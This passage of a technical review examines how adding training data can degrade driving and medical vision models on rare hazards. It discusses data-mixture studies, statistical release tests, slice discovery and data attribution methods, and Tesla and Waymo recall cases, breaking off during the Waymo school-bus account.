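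Half-hidden pedestrians probably look different to a detector from those in full view, so their share of the training images should matter more than the share of pedestrians in red coats, who probably don't look different. A developer could measure this difference before paying for labels, although the estimated distance tends to be too high for small groups, and the smallest group in the skin data had only 60 images. Alloula and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so each image they added replaced another. Their results don't establish what happens when a developer keeps all the old images and adds new ones.

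### Adding rare driving events from two sources

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, trained NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 on additional data. This driving model has 10 billion parameters and turns camera images into a path for the car. They tested it in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets in 3D and redraws the camera images as the car moves, so bad steering affects the images the model receives next.

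They fine-tuned three versions of the model. The first was trained on 10,000 randomly chosen drives, the second on those drives plus rare events from NVIDIA's own recordings, and the third on all of that plus rare events from Waymo's public dataset. Each version made three passes through its training data. The scores below are AlpaSim's driving scores, and higher is better.

| | Random drives only | With NVIDIA's rare events | With NVIDIA's and Waymo's |
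|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, all scenarios | 11.1% | 0% | 5.6% |
| Collisions, complex intersections | 25.0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Score, complex intersections | 0.659 | 0.743 | 0.691 |
| Score, cyclists | 0.670 | 0.688 | 0.691 |
| Score, uncommon vehicles | 0.733 | 0.758 | 0.735 |
| Score, work zones | 0.936 | 0.938 | 0.958 |

On a quick reading, the table seems to illustrate the problem clearly. Well-chosen data eliminates collisions, then adding more real data from another company brings some of them back, while the scores for cyclists and work zones rise slightly.

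However, the collision rates are based on very few events. The paper describes 53 events, each run twice, but its percentages fit 18 scenarios: eight intersections, six with uncommon vehicles, two with cyclists and two work zones. Weighting the category scores by these counts also reproduces the paper's overall scores. With 18 scenarios, 11.1% is two scenarios, 5.6% is one, and 12.5% is one of the eight intersections. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference between 18 and 53.

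On that count, the harm from Waymo's data amounts to a single scenario. If two equally safe versions have one collision between them, one version must look worse than the other. The fall from two collisions to none is also weak evidence, because if two equally safe versions had two collisions between them, both would occur in the first version about a quarter of the time. A version with no collisions in 18 scenarios could still have a true collision rate of 15%. Only the first drop in the collision rate, from 58.8% before any fine-tuning to 11.1% after it, is large enough that it would rarely occur by chance.

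The driving scores are better evidence of a loss at intersections. Liu and colleagues trained a second pair of models on videos that kept the front camera's recording but used a video generator for the side views. In that pair, adding Waymo's events lowered the intersection score from 0.747 to 0.699, much as it had with real recordings. In both pairs, the addition erased more than half of the gain from NVIDIA's events. The other three categories improved in the second pair, and the average score stayed at 0.748, so the average alone would not have revealed the loss.

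The researchers also offer a plausible explanation. Many of the test intersections have cones that override the lane markings or people directing traffic by hand. NVIDIA's rare events included 671 examples of temporary or poorly marked routes and 62 of people directing traffic. Waymo's rare events included 52 of the first kind and none of the second. Waymo's intersections were mostly ordinary, with clear lanes, so adding them reduced the share of unusual intersections in the training data.

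A model with 10 billion parameters therefore seems to have become worse at one kind of scene after correctly recorded data was added, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that greater capacity resolves such conflicts. But each mixture has only one result, and eight intersections are a small sample even for an average score. Liu and colleagues also did not try the obvious remedy of giving NVIDIA's intersections more weight after adding Waymo's data. If that restored the score without lowering the others, the loss would be an argument for better data selection.

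### A better total with a loss on one kind of hazard

In *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards*, Rickesh, Vinodh and Kamath (2026) report another possible loss in a large model. They used Gemma-4-12B, a Google model that accepts images and text, and WaymoQA, a test of multiple-choice questions about driving scenes recorded by eight cameras.

This was reward tuning rather than simply adding data. The model answered each training question eight times, an automatic check scored the answers, and training made the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely. The results compare the model before and after tuning, so they can't show the effect of a particular set of new images.

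Tuning raised accuracy on 5,519 test questions from 73.78% to 75.43%. The model corrected 215 of its earlier errors but made 124 new ones. On safety-critical prediction questions, such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross, correct answers fell from 542 to 530 out of 659.

The gain has a 95% interval of 0.84 to 2.41 points, which accounts for all the questions coming from 54 scenes. The loss in safety-critical prediction has no interval, and the researchers don't report how many answers in that category changed in each direction. If answers there changed as often as elsewhere, about 40 of the 659 changed, perhaps 26 for the worse and 14 for the better. If changes in either direction were equally likely, an imbalance at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and the test has thirteen categories in which it could have appeared. The evidence that this category didn't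 share in the general improvement is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it got worse.

Rickesh and colleagues describe the result as a trade of safety-critical accuracy for routine accuracy. Their own counts for the other safety-critical categories don't fit that description well:

| Safety-critical questions | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 253 | 165 | 167 |
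| Prediction | 659 | 542 | 530 |
| Planning | 607 | 448 | 465 |
| Scene understanding | 281 | 206 | 211 |
| Scene description | 158 | 91 | 96 |
| All five | 1,958 | 1,452 | 1,469 |

Overall safety-critical accuracy rose from 74.2% to 75.0%. The largest gain was in ordinary perception and prediction, where the model answered 41 more questions correctly.

The mechanism they propose is still a real concern for rare cases. A correct answer earned the same reward whether the question was about a parked car or a child near the kerb. When all eight answers to a question were equally good or equally bad, the model learned nothing from that question, because it learned only from answers that were better or worse than the group's average. By the end of training, every logged group of answers was like this. Hard questions that the model always got wrong would have taught it no more than easy ones. Rickesh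 and colleagues suggest a larger reward for safety-critical questions but haven't tested it. A larger reward wouldn't help when all eight answers are wrong, because there would still be no better answer to reinforce.

### Choosing the mixture by driving results

A developer with a large pool of recordings could search for a good mixture instead of guessing one. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, built such a search, called AutoScale. They kept 85,000 real driving scenes fixed and chose additions from a pool of more than 360,000 synthetic ones:

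1. A network summarises each scene as a list of numbers covering the road layout, the traffic and the car's own movement. Software then sorts the scenes into 64 clusters.
2. The researchers train a driving model and test it on 20,000 simulated scenes held back for this purpose, with a separate score for each cluster.
3. A simple formula, fitted to the rounds so far, estimates how each cluster's score would change if its share of the training data, or the share of a similar cluster, went up.
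4. The software shifts the mixture in the most promising direction and retrieves synthetic scenes that resemble the ones the model handled badly.
5. The researchers retrain and test again, for five rounds in all.

They tried this with two driving models, DiffusionDrive and TransFuser, on a benchmark of difficult scenes with a maximum score of 100.

| Synthetic scenes added | DiffusionDrive | TransFuser |
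|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 24.4 |
| 147,000, unselected | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| 237,000 of another type, unselected | 32.6 | 30.2 |
| 50,000, selected | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| 100,000, selected | 33.5 | 33.3 |

Selecting scenes clearly reduces the amount of training data needed. With DiffusionDrive, 50,000 selected scenes did about as well as 237,000 unselected ones, while 50,000 drawn evenly from the pool scored only 29.5. On a broader benchmark of ordinary driving, though, 100,000 selected scenes and 237,000 unselected ones tied at 85.9.

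The total combines nine scores, including ones for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress, and some of these fell while the total rose. When the researchers added the 147,000 unselected scenes to DiffusionDrive's training data, its total on the difficult benchmark rose by 2.9 points. But in the benchmark's second stage, which consists of 4,164 generated scenes, its score for staying on the road fell from 72.8 to 67.7.

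Selecting the training scenes didn't prevent such trade-offs. When the number of selected scenes doubled from 50,000 to 100,000, DiffusionDrive's total score rose from 32.4 to 33.5, but its second-stage score for avoiding collisions fell from 87.8 to 83.4. A developer who chose the version with the higher total would have chosen the one that collided more. The drop may be due more to chance in training than to the extra scenes, because TransFuser's score on the same collision measure rose from 84.4 to 88.0 when its selected scenes doubled.

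These trade-offs are possible because AutoScale maximises an average over clusters, each weighted by its share of the 20,000 test scenes. Rare kinds of scene therefore have little effect on the average, much as in ordinary training. The retrieval step partly offsets this by favouring scenes that resemble failures. Ruan and colleagues report clear gains in most of the weakest clusters, but they don't give results for named hazards such as half-hidden pedestrians.

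Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, use fewer rounds of full training and more forecasting. Their method, MOSAIC, divides the pool into clusters, for example by city, and runs small trials to see how quickly each one improves the driving score. It then fits a curve to each cluster:

gain from n clips = a(1 − e^(−n/τ))

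where a is the most that the cluster can ever add and τ sets how fast its value runs out. The software adds one clip at a time, always from the cluster whose next clip promises the largest gain.

Suppose clips from Boston can add at most 4 points, with τ = 500, and clips from Las Vegas can add at most 6, with τ = 3,000. The first Boston clip adds about 4/500, or 0.008 points, and the first Las Vegas clip adds about 6/3,000, or 0.002. MOSAIC would take about 690 clips from Boston before the next one added as little as the first Las Vegas clip, and would then draw on both cities.

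Using a model that won a driving competition in 2024, MOSAIC matched the results of training on the full pool while using 42% fewer clips. It also outperformed simpler selection methods with up to about 80% less added data. But its curves describe one combined score, and the method assumes that each cluster contributes independently of the others. It therefore can't predict a conflict like the one in OpenLongTail, where a source that helps with work zones reduces the gains from another source at intersections.

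Neither method limits how much the model may lose on any one hazard, but both could. In AutoScale, the developer could maximise the lowest cluster score instead of the average, which is close to what Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose, or reject any mixture that lowers a critical cluster's score by more than a set amount. MOSAIC could fit a separate curve for each hazard. However, a rare hazard's score comes from few test scenes, so the search might optimise for noise.

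### An experiment that would separate size from mixture

None of these studies varies model size, data mixture and whether new data is added together while measuring rare hazards over several training runs. An experiment that did so would need scenes sorted by hazard. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a possible starting point, with 20,000 real 20-second clips of difficult driving. A language model proposed a scenario type for each clip, such as work zones, vulnerable road users or poor visibility, and people then checked it. The dataset includes a clip only if the unusual event should have made the car brake, yield or otherwise change its behavior.

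A research team could take models of three sizes, say 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, and train each on three datasets:

- the old data alone
- the old data plus a large addition from another company's cars, simply merged
- the same old and new data, with the shares chosen by a method like AutoScale or MOSAIC

Training each combination with five random seeds would take 45 runs. Training time would increase in proportion to dataset size. The team would use half of the hazard types to choose the mixture and keep the other half hidden until the end.

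| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The simple merger harms the small models but not the largest | Capacity cures the losses |
| The simple merger does harm at every size, and the chosen mixture does none | The mixture decides |
| The chosen mixture protects the hazards used to choose it but not the hidden ones | Selection moves the losses to hazards that nobody is measuring |
| Hazard scores don't fall on average, but individual copies differ | Most apparent losses come from chance in retraining |

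The first two results would both please people who favor more, better-chosen data, but one would lead a company to buy computing power and the other to buy better labels and search tools. The third would be the worst for developers, because a release gate built around the same list of hazards would also miss the loss.

Huang and colleagues keep 1,000 clips as a private test set, which would leave only about 100 for each of ten hazard types. A larger test set would need several thousand more clips, either held back from the team's training data or supplied by a company with its own fleet.

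Cost is less of an obstacle if the team fine-tunes existing models. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their 10-billion-parameter model on eight graphics processors. But fine-tuning could understate the losses for a company that trains from scratch. In Alloula and colleagues' experiments, a group's share of the data mattered much more when the researchers trained the whole network than when they trained only its last layer.

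## Can tests detect a loss on rare cases and trace it to the added data?

A release gate protects people only if its test can tell a real loss from chance, which is hard for rare cases because there are few images to test on. A developer who finds a loss must then work out which training images caused it, or the next retraining may repeat it.

### Counting the cases that changed

In the earlier example, misses among 200 critical images rose from 20 to 40. Both versions processed the same images, so the developer can compare them image by image. Suppose the counts are:

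| | New version finds the pedestrian | New version misses the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Old version found the pedestrian | 155 | 25 |
| Old version missed the pedestrian | 5 | 15 |

The 170 images on which the versions agree don't help show which is better. If neither were better, each of the other 30 would be equally likely to favor either version. The exact form of McNemar's test then gives a 0.0003 chance of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5. This p-value is far below the 0.05 that researchers usually require, so it is clear evidence that the new version is worse.

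The totals alone would be weaker evidence, because treating 20 and 40 misses as results from two separate sets of images gives a p-value of about 0.005. If the new model had missed 40 pedestrians that the old one caught, and caught 20 that the old one missed, the totals would be the same, but the p-value would be about 0.01 because more of the images would have changed by chance.

With the same rates on 50 images, misses would rise from 5 to 10, with about 6 newly missed and 1 newly caught. The p-value is then

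2 × (7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 0.125

The miss rate has doubled again, but the result isn't significant. Even with no new catches, it would take at least six new misses to reach significance. With only two night scenes, as in Hüger's 1,000 frames, a new miss of the pedestrian in each would still give a p-value of 0.5.

These calculations treat the images as independent, but frames from the same video aren't. If the 200 images are ten frames from each of 20 recordings, and results within a recording have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 36, independent images.

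### Why "no significant loss" does not mean "no loss"

On the 50 images, the best estimate of the loss is still ten points, and the data fit anything from roughly no loss to a loss of 20 points. A developer who reads the result as "no loss" would release a version that may miss twice as many pedestrians. Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the claim rested on a non-significant difference.

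The remedy is to require the developer to show that any loss is acceptably small. The developer sets a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest acceptable loss, and releases the new version only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss lies below that margin. A small test set then makes release harder, because it produces a wide interval.

The margin should be the smallest difference that matters to the people affected, according to *Superiority and non-inferiority*, a paper on clinical trials. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 percentage points among trials that set it as a difference in proportions. With that margin, a detector that misses 10% of half-hidden pedestrians could miss nearly twice as many after the new data is added and still pass.

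A small margin needs many cases. *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, the plan for a dental trial, gives the usual formula for paired results. For an 80% chance of detecting a loss at the 5% level, it becomes

n = [1.96√(a + b) + 0.84√(a + b − (a − b)²)]² / (a − b)²

where a is the share of cases newly missed and b the share newly caught. Suppose chance alone turns 5% of cases each way, slightly less than Yan and colleagues found on ImageNet after retraining on unchanged data. The loss comes on top of that.

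| True loss | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 56 |
| 10 points | 155 |
| 5 points | 470 |
| 2 points | 2,350 |
| 1 point | 8,600 |

Detecting a loss half as large takes roughly three times as many cases when the loss is large, and nearly four times as many when it is small. If the two versions are equally good, ruling out a loss of a given size takes about as many cases as detecting one. A suite of 200 cases will usually reveal a loss of about 8.5 points or more.

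A gate that compares only the two scores, without an interval, is often wrong. With 200 cases and a limit of one point, it would block about three in ten versions that are as good as the old one and pass about one in five that are three points worse.

Repeated testing can also permit the slow decline described earlier, which drug researchers call *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep in software updates in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. It occurred often under simple rules that tested every candidate at the same significance level, whether they compared it with the first version or the current one. Each test has some chance of approving a bad version, so a long series will approve several. Their alternative policy limits the expected number of bad approvals across the series and tests only on newly collected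 data. It greatly reduced bio-creep while still approving most of the useful updates, though the simulations assumed that the patient population never changed.

### What a clean result proves

A developer may also want to know whether a new version is safe enough by itself. If it misses none of n cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This *rule of three* holds because a detector with miss rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of missing none, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A perfect score on 300 pedestrians shows only that the detector misses fewer than about 1 in 100. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 cases if it misses none, and about 4,700 if it misses one.

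### Testing a hundred slices at once

Testing more slices makes a developer more likely to detect a real loss, but also more likely to find a false one by chance. If a developer tests 100 independent slices at the 5% level and nothing has changed, about five will show a significant difference, and about half of those will be losses. The probability of finding at least one false loss is 92%.

One precaution is to divide the threshold by the number of slices, which here gives 0.0005. The result of 25 new misses against 5 new catches would still pass, but detecting a given loss would take about 2.4 times as many cases. Another precaution is to treat the first round as a search and retest only the suspicious slices on new images. For language models, *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) likewise accepts automatic searches as a source of suspects, provided that researchers validate them separately.

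Margins create the opposite problem, because harmless versions can fail. If a new version must pass a separate test for each of ten hazards, and a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only about an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 90% takes about 2.3 times as many cases per hazard. A developer with a long list of hazards and small test suites would reject almost every update, good or bad, and would be tempted to loosen the margins.

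### Subsets that nobody has labelled

All of these tests require someone to have already named the slice. *Hidden stratification* means that a class contains unlabelled subsets on which a model may perform very differently. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* describes the best-known example, a network that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays with an overall AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

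The drain had become a cue for the disease. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one, so the overall score mostly measured how well the network did on patients doctors were already treating. An untreated collapsed lung can kill. If a hospital added thousands of X-rays with drains to the training set, the overall score could rise while the network got worse at finding untreated patients, and no label in the data would show the decline.

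In the same paper, a network found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. The test set had just 38 subtle fractures. By the formula above, a paired test would usually detect a new version's loss on them only if it exceeded 25 percentage points.

Doctors can label more subsets in advance, but only those they think of. Reviewers found the chest drains by looking through errors, but they can easily overlook a pattern that occurs only a few times. Existing records are of limited help. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures don't always correspond to the information developers have.

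Counting combinations of labels is an easy way to find some gaps, because a class and an attribute can each be common but rarely occur together. *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (Ahammed, Cui and colleagues, 2026) counted pairs of diagnosis and visual finding in a collection of skin images. In 34% of the pairs, the finding appeared in fewer than 5% of the images with that diagnosis. Some of those pairs are rare in medicine, so a low count shows where to check for a gap but doesn't prove there is one.

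### Searching for failing slices automatically

Slice discovery methods look for groups of similar images on which a model often fails. Domino, a 2022 method that later studies use for comparison, works in three steps, which Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, summarise:

1. **Embed.** A separate network, trained to match pictures with text, turns each test image into a list of numbers. Similar images get similar numbers.
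2. **Cluster the errors.** Software groups images that lie close together and on which the model makes the same kind of mistake.
3. **Describe the cluster.** The network also turns phrases into numbers, so the software can pick the phrase closest to the cluster, for example "a person behind a van".

An engineer then checks whether the description fits the images and collects new images to test it. The description can be badly wrong, as when Domino produced the word "man" for a group of misclassified women in CelebA.

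To measure how well such methods work, researchers plant slices with known faults or use faults they already know about. The usual score takes the ten images that a method ranks highest in its best-matching slice and counts how many belong to the known one. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, compared four methods on a public benchmark:

| Cause of the planted failure | Best method | Domino | Weakest method |
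|---|---|---|---|
| Slice is rare in training | 61% | 53% | 18% |
| Misleading correlation | 47% | 36% | 26% |
| Wrong labels | 61% | 52% | 29% |

The best method was the researchers' own. Even so, about four of its ten top images for a rare slice came from somewhere else.

Results vary widely with the set-up. On Waterbirds, Domino scored 53% with an ordinary network in Konforti and colleagues' comparison and 100% in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *GH-ESD* (2025). One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues took their test images from the training set, where waterbirds on land are very rare, while the official validation set contains many more. A developer searching for an unknown fault is usually in the harder position of having few examples of it. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard evaluation, because nobody has a complete list of a model's real failing slices.

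*GH-ESD* comes closest to the pedestrian problem because it searches for the errors of object detectors. A language model proposes possible causes, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A second model scores how well each object fits the description, and the software keeps the proposed cause if errors become more common as the fit improves. The method recovered 90% of the slices that three experts had defined, and 74% of its proposals matched one of those slices. The language model that proposed the causes also judged these matches. An older method that combined simple tags recovered 71%, but it produced 3,666 slices, about two-thirds of them irrelevant.

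The benchmark task was easier than it would be in a company because the researchers replaced every prediction outside the expert-defined slices with the right answer, leaving no other errors to interfere with the search. Even so, there were too few examples of cars heavily hidden by trees for the software to produce a conclusive result. Automatic search can find a slice that nobody thought of, but only if the test set contains enough examples of it.

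Training on medical images encourages a network to ignore differences that don't matter for the diagnosis, such as small variations in how a scanner records an image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that methods that cluster the network's features can therefore miss the variations that cause errors.

These evaluations look for slices where one model fails, not where a new model has become worse. To find the latter, a developer could cluster only the negative flips (cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong). Many of these flips happen by chance, so each cluster would still need a paired test on new images.

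### Retraining without one source at a time

McNemar's test can show that one trained copy is worse than another, but not that the added data caused the difference. To show that, the developer needs several copies trained with the added data and several trained without it. Averaging over copies also cancels much of the random variation in which images each copy gets right, so the developer can detect an effect of the data with fewer test images than it takes to judge a single copy.

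If the added data came from several sources, the most direct way to find the harmful one is to retrain with each source left out in turn. With ten sources and five random seeds, this takes 50 runs, plus five with all the data. If performance on half-hidden pedestrians recovers only when the recordings from one city are left out, those recordings are probably the cause. *GUDA* (2026) uses this kind of retraining as the standard for judging faster methods on image generators, leaving out one group of images at a time.

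A test that leaves out one source can miss a fault that two sources share. If both lack labels for pedestrians, a model trained without one still learns the same error from the other. Removing a source also shrinks the training set, so the developer should compare the result with that of removing the same number of images at random.

Retraining a model to measure the effect of each image takes too many runs to be practical. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment that measured the effect of removing each of 50 training passages from a small language model. It took 2,550 training runs because the results were averaged over 50 seeds. At 50 runs per image, testing every image in NVIDIA's addition of roughly 17,000 would take about 850,000 runs.

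### Scoring each training image

*Data attribution* estimates the effect of each training example without retraining for each one. The worked example here is D3M, a method that Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) present in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*. It approximates a trained network's result on a test image z as a sum over the training set D:

result on z ≈ Σ τ(z)ᵢ, summed over the training images i in D

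Each score τ(z)ᵢ estimates how much training image i helps or hurts the network on z. The scores come from comparing gradients, the directions in which training on each image would change the network's parameters. If the gradients of a training image and a test image point in similar directions, training on the first probably helps with the second. Jain and colleagues averaged the scores over 100 trained copies of the network.

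They then took four steps:

1. They averaged the scores within each group of test images, such as old women, to get τ(g)ᵢ for group g.
2. They combined the groups into one score per training image, with more weight on groups where the network's loss ℓ was high:

   Aᵢ = Σ e^ℓ(g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ e^ℓ(g)

3. They removed every training image with a negative score.
4. They retrained the network on the rest.

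Suppose there are only two groups, old women with a loss of 1.2 and young women with a loss of 0.2. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A photograph that helps young women by 0.4 and hurts old women by 0.3 scores 0.27 × 0.4 − 0.73 × 0.3, or about −0.11. D3M removes this photograph, although the photograph helps more than it hurts when both groups count equally.

The main test was to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA portraits. Young women and old men were overrepresented in the 50,000 training images, so the network could use gender as a clue to age.

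| Training | Needs group labels for the training images? | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All images | No | 56.7% |
| Groups cut to equal size | Yes | 68.5% |
| Groups reweighted | Yes | 75.6% |
| D3M | No, only for the validation images | 75.6% |

Making the groups equal would have required discarding 30,000 images. D3M achieved a better result by removing fewer than half as many. The lowest scores went to images labelled "young" that showed gray hair, and to images labelled "old" that showed a light beard or bushy eyebrows. The researchers found that many of these images were mislabelled, such as those with platinum blond hair tagged as gray. The scores therefore revealed a fault that counting the images in each group would have missed. Removing all images with the five worst combinations of label and feature raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%.

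A version of D3M that uses no group labels sorts test images by which training images their predictions depend on, and treats the most distinct set as the neglected group. It matched D3M on this task, at 76.0%, but reached 81.0% on Waterbirds, compared with D3M's 87.2%.

A safety engineer shouldn't delete images based on these scores alone. Some young people have gray hair, and an image that looks harmful because it is unusual may be a correctly labelled rare case. The engineer could keep that data by reviewing the lowest-scoring images first and correcting any wrong labels.

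### Tracing a loss back through training

D3M's scores are only rough for individual images. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) repeatedly removed a random 1% of a small classifier's training images, retrained it, and compared the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones. The correlation was about 0.25 for earlier methods, including the one behind D3M's scores, and 0.96 for their own method. D3M may have worked despite this because it averages its scores over whole groups of images and many copies of the model.

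MAGIC works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how the final result would change if each image's weight changed slightly. It fixes all the random choices, so the calculation applies to one trained copy of the model. A developer needs this to find out why a specific version misses a pedestrian. Averaging the calculations over several copies gives the typical effect of the data.

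Tracing one result costs three to five times as much as training the network once. With 25 newly missed pedestrians, that would mean 25 such calculations. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, show that one backward pass can trace any weighted sum of results, because derivatives of sums are sums of derivatives. The developer can therefore trace the average loss on all 25 at once. Adding up the scores of the images in one batch then predicts what would happen without it:

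change in loss if batch S is removed ≈ −Σ gᵢ, summed over the images i in S

where gᵢ is the rise in the slice's loss per unit of extra weight on image i. Suppose that the scores of all the added images sum to 0.08, and that 2,000 motorway images account for 0.07 of it. The developer would look at the motorway images first. Doing this for five copies costs as much as 15 to 25 training runs, compared with 55 for leaving out each of ten sources, and it gives a score for every image as well as every source.

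The prediction is a straight-line approximation, so it gets worse as more data is removed. It was near perfect at 1% of the training set and noticeably weaker at 20%. It would work for an addition the size of NVIDIA's, about 2%, but not for one that doubles the dataset. Ilyas and Engstrom also removed images at random, while a batch from one city or hospital differs systematically from the rest, so the effect of removing it may be harder to predict. Some training procedures need changes before the method works. The vision tests in both papers used a small network and CIFAR-10, not a detector trained on road images. For now, a developer should use the scores to choose what to leave out and then retrain to confirm the cause.

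### Collecting or generating more rare cases

More test cases help with nearly all of these problems, and a developer can use a search tool to find them instead of relying on a random sample. If one in ten of the tool's picks is right, the developer would have to check about 23,500 images by hand to find the 2,350 cases needed to detect a two-point loss. That is slightly more than the 19,000 images that NVIDIA had annotated for its night addition. However, the cases the tool finds are likely to be easier than average, because a pedestrian who is nearly invisible to the detector may also be hard for the search tool to find.

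A generator or simulator can produce thousands of rare cases without anyone having to encounter them on the road or stage them by placing a child in front of a car. It can also show exactly the same street with the pedestrian 20%, 50% and 80% hidden, so the developer can see where each version of the vision system begins to fail. Real recordings almost never allow this comparison.

As described earlier, synthetic test cases favour a version trained on images from the same generator. Testing on a thousand variations of 20 scenes also gives precise results for those scenes but much less information about other streets. And because the generator produces only the situations engineers request, the miss rate on its images doesn't measure the miss rate on the road.

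The worst mistake is to pool synthetic and real results. Suppose the new version does one point better than the old one on 2,000 synthetic cases and four points worse on 200 real ones. The combined score shows a gain of about half a point. The loss on real cases isn't statistically significant by itself, since its confidence interval runs from a loss of more than eight points to a slight gain. But the synthetic result doesn't make a real loss less likely unless results on the generator's cases have correctly predicted real differences between earlier versions. Until a developer has checked this, a synthetic pass is weak evidence of safety, though a synthetic failure is still a good reason to investigate.

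### Which losses a fleet can detect

How small a detectable loss can be depends on how often the hazard occurs. Take the earlier fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 100 km a day, and suppose that its search tools find every case, which is optimistic. Using the same assumptions as before, a year of recordings would give:

| The hazard occurs once every | Real cases in a year | Smallest loss the test will usually detect |
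|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 36,500 | 0.5 points |
| 1 million km | 365 | 6 points |
| 10 million km | 37 | 27 points |
| 100 million km | 4 | None |

For a hospital that sees one collapsed lung a day, the limit is also about six points after a year. If only a fifth of those patients have no drain, the limit for this untreated group is well over 15 points.

Losses too small to detect reliably can still injure people. In this fleet, a five-point loss on the hazard that occurs once every million kilometres would cause about 18 more misses a year. A 20-point loss on the hazard ten times rarer would cause about seven.

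Release tests can therefore catch moderate losses on hazards that a large fleet encounters every day or so, if someone has identified the hazard and collected examples of it. For a hazard that the whole fleet encounters only a few times a year, tests on real images can't detect even a total failure with any confidence, so the developer depends on simulation, precautions in training, and other parts of the car, such as a lidar or radar system that can stop it without the camera.

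## What the record of deployed systems shows

Some safety losses get past release tests and reach the public. Recall reports document at least two updates, one at Tesla and one at Waymo, that made cars worse at a task where failure could injure people. No one appears to have shown publicly that a change in training data caused such a loss in a deployed vision system, whether in driving, medical imaging or any other use. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because companies rarely disclose whether they changed the training data.

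### Tesla's one-day release

Tesla had said it would release version 10.3 of FSD Beta, a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" driver-assistance software, on Friday 22 October 2021. On Saturday its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that internal testers had found a "regression in some left turns at traffic lights" and that a fix was in progress, Reuters journalists Teixeira and Jin reported. Tesla released the software late that night. By Sunday morning customers were reporting collision warnings when there was no danger, and some cars braked for no reason. Tesla went back to version 10.2 less than a day after the release.

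In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), Tesla put the number of affected cars at 11,704 and traced the fault to the car's two chips, one of which sleeps in certain parked modes to save power. When the car woke up, the chips could lose communication with each other, and the neural networks that process video then ran less regularly than they should. The networks computed negative speeds for nearby vehicles, which set off the warnings and the brakes. Tesla reproduced the fault by Sunday evening and began sending out a corrected version on Monday. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* identifies the recalled firmware as FSD Beta 10.3. In an amended report that December, Tesla raised the count to 11,728 cars and listed 39 customer reports but no known crashes or injuries.

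The stated cause therefore did not involve training data. To a driver, though, the fault would have looked just like a network that had become worse at judging speed after retraining. Engineers who ran the same network on stored images in a data centre would probably have found nothing wrong, since the fault depended on the car's own chips waking up. The left-turn regression is more likely to have come from retraining, but Musk gave no cause for it and the recall report does not mention it.

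Musk defended the release by saying that internal testers can't cover every hardware configuration in all conditions. That is true, but it meant that customers found the fault on public roads. Relatively few cars were affected because Tesla had sent the update only to its early-access drivers.

### A remark about the training mix

In 2024, Musk came closest to blaming training data for a regression. People who tried FSD 12.4.1 complained that it hesitated, braked for no reason and changed lanes needlessly. *Tesla FSD V12.4.1 Doesn't Live up to the Hype*, published by autoevolution, called this a huge regression from earlier versions. One tester, whose video InsideEVs described, found 12.4.1 better than 12.3 in some respects but had to take over more often.

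Tesla's version 12.4.2 needed fewer interventions, in which the driver takes control, but it drove less smoothly. Recordings of interventions are a natural source of rare failures for Tesla's data engine. According to autoevolution, however, Musk partly blamed the rougher driving on "too much training on interventions and not enough on normal driving."

That would support the view that the mix of data determines the result. But it is a single remark without figures, and nobody outside Tesla can check it against networks trained on other mixtures. InsideEVs criticised a reviewer for repeating it without question. Musk was also describing a loss of smoothness, which is more often a nuisance than a danger. A driver can feel a jerky ride within minutes but may drive thousands of miles before meeting a rare hazard.

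### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Children may be crossing the road, and the bus can hide them. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus close to students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side.

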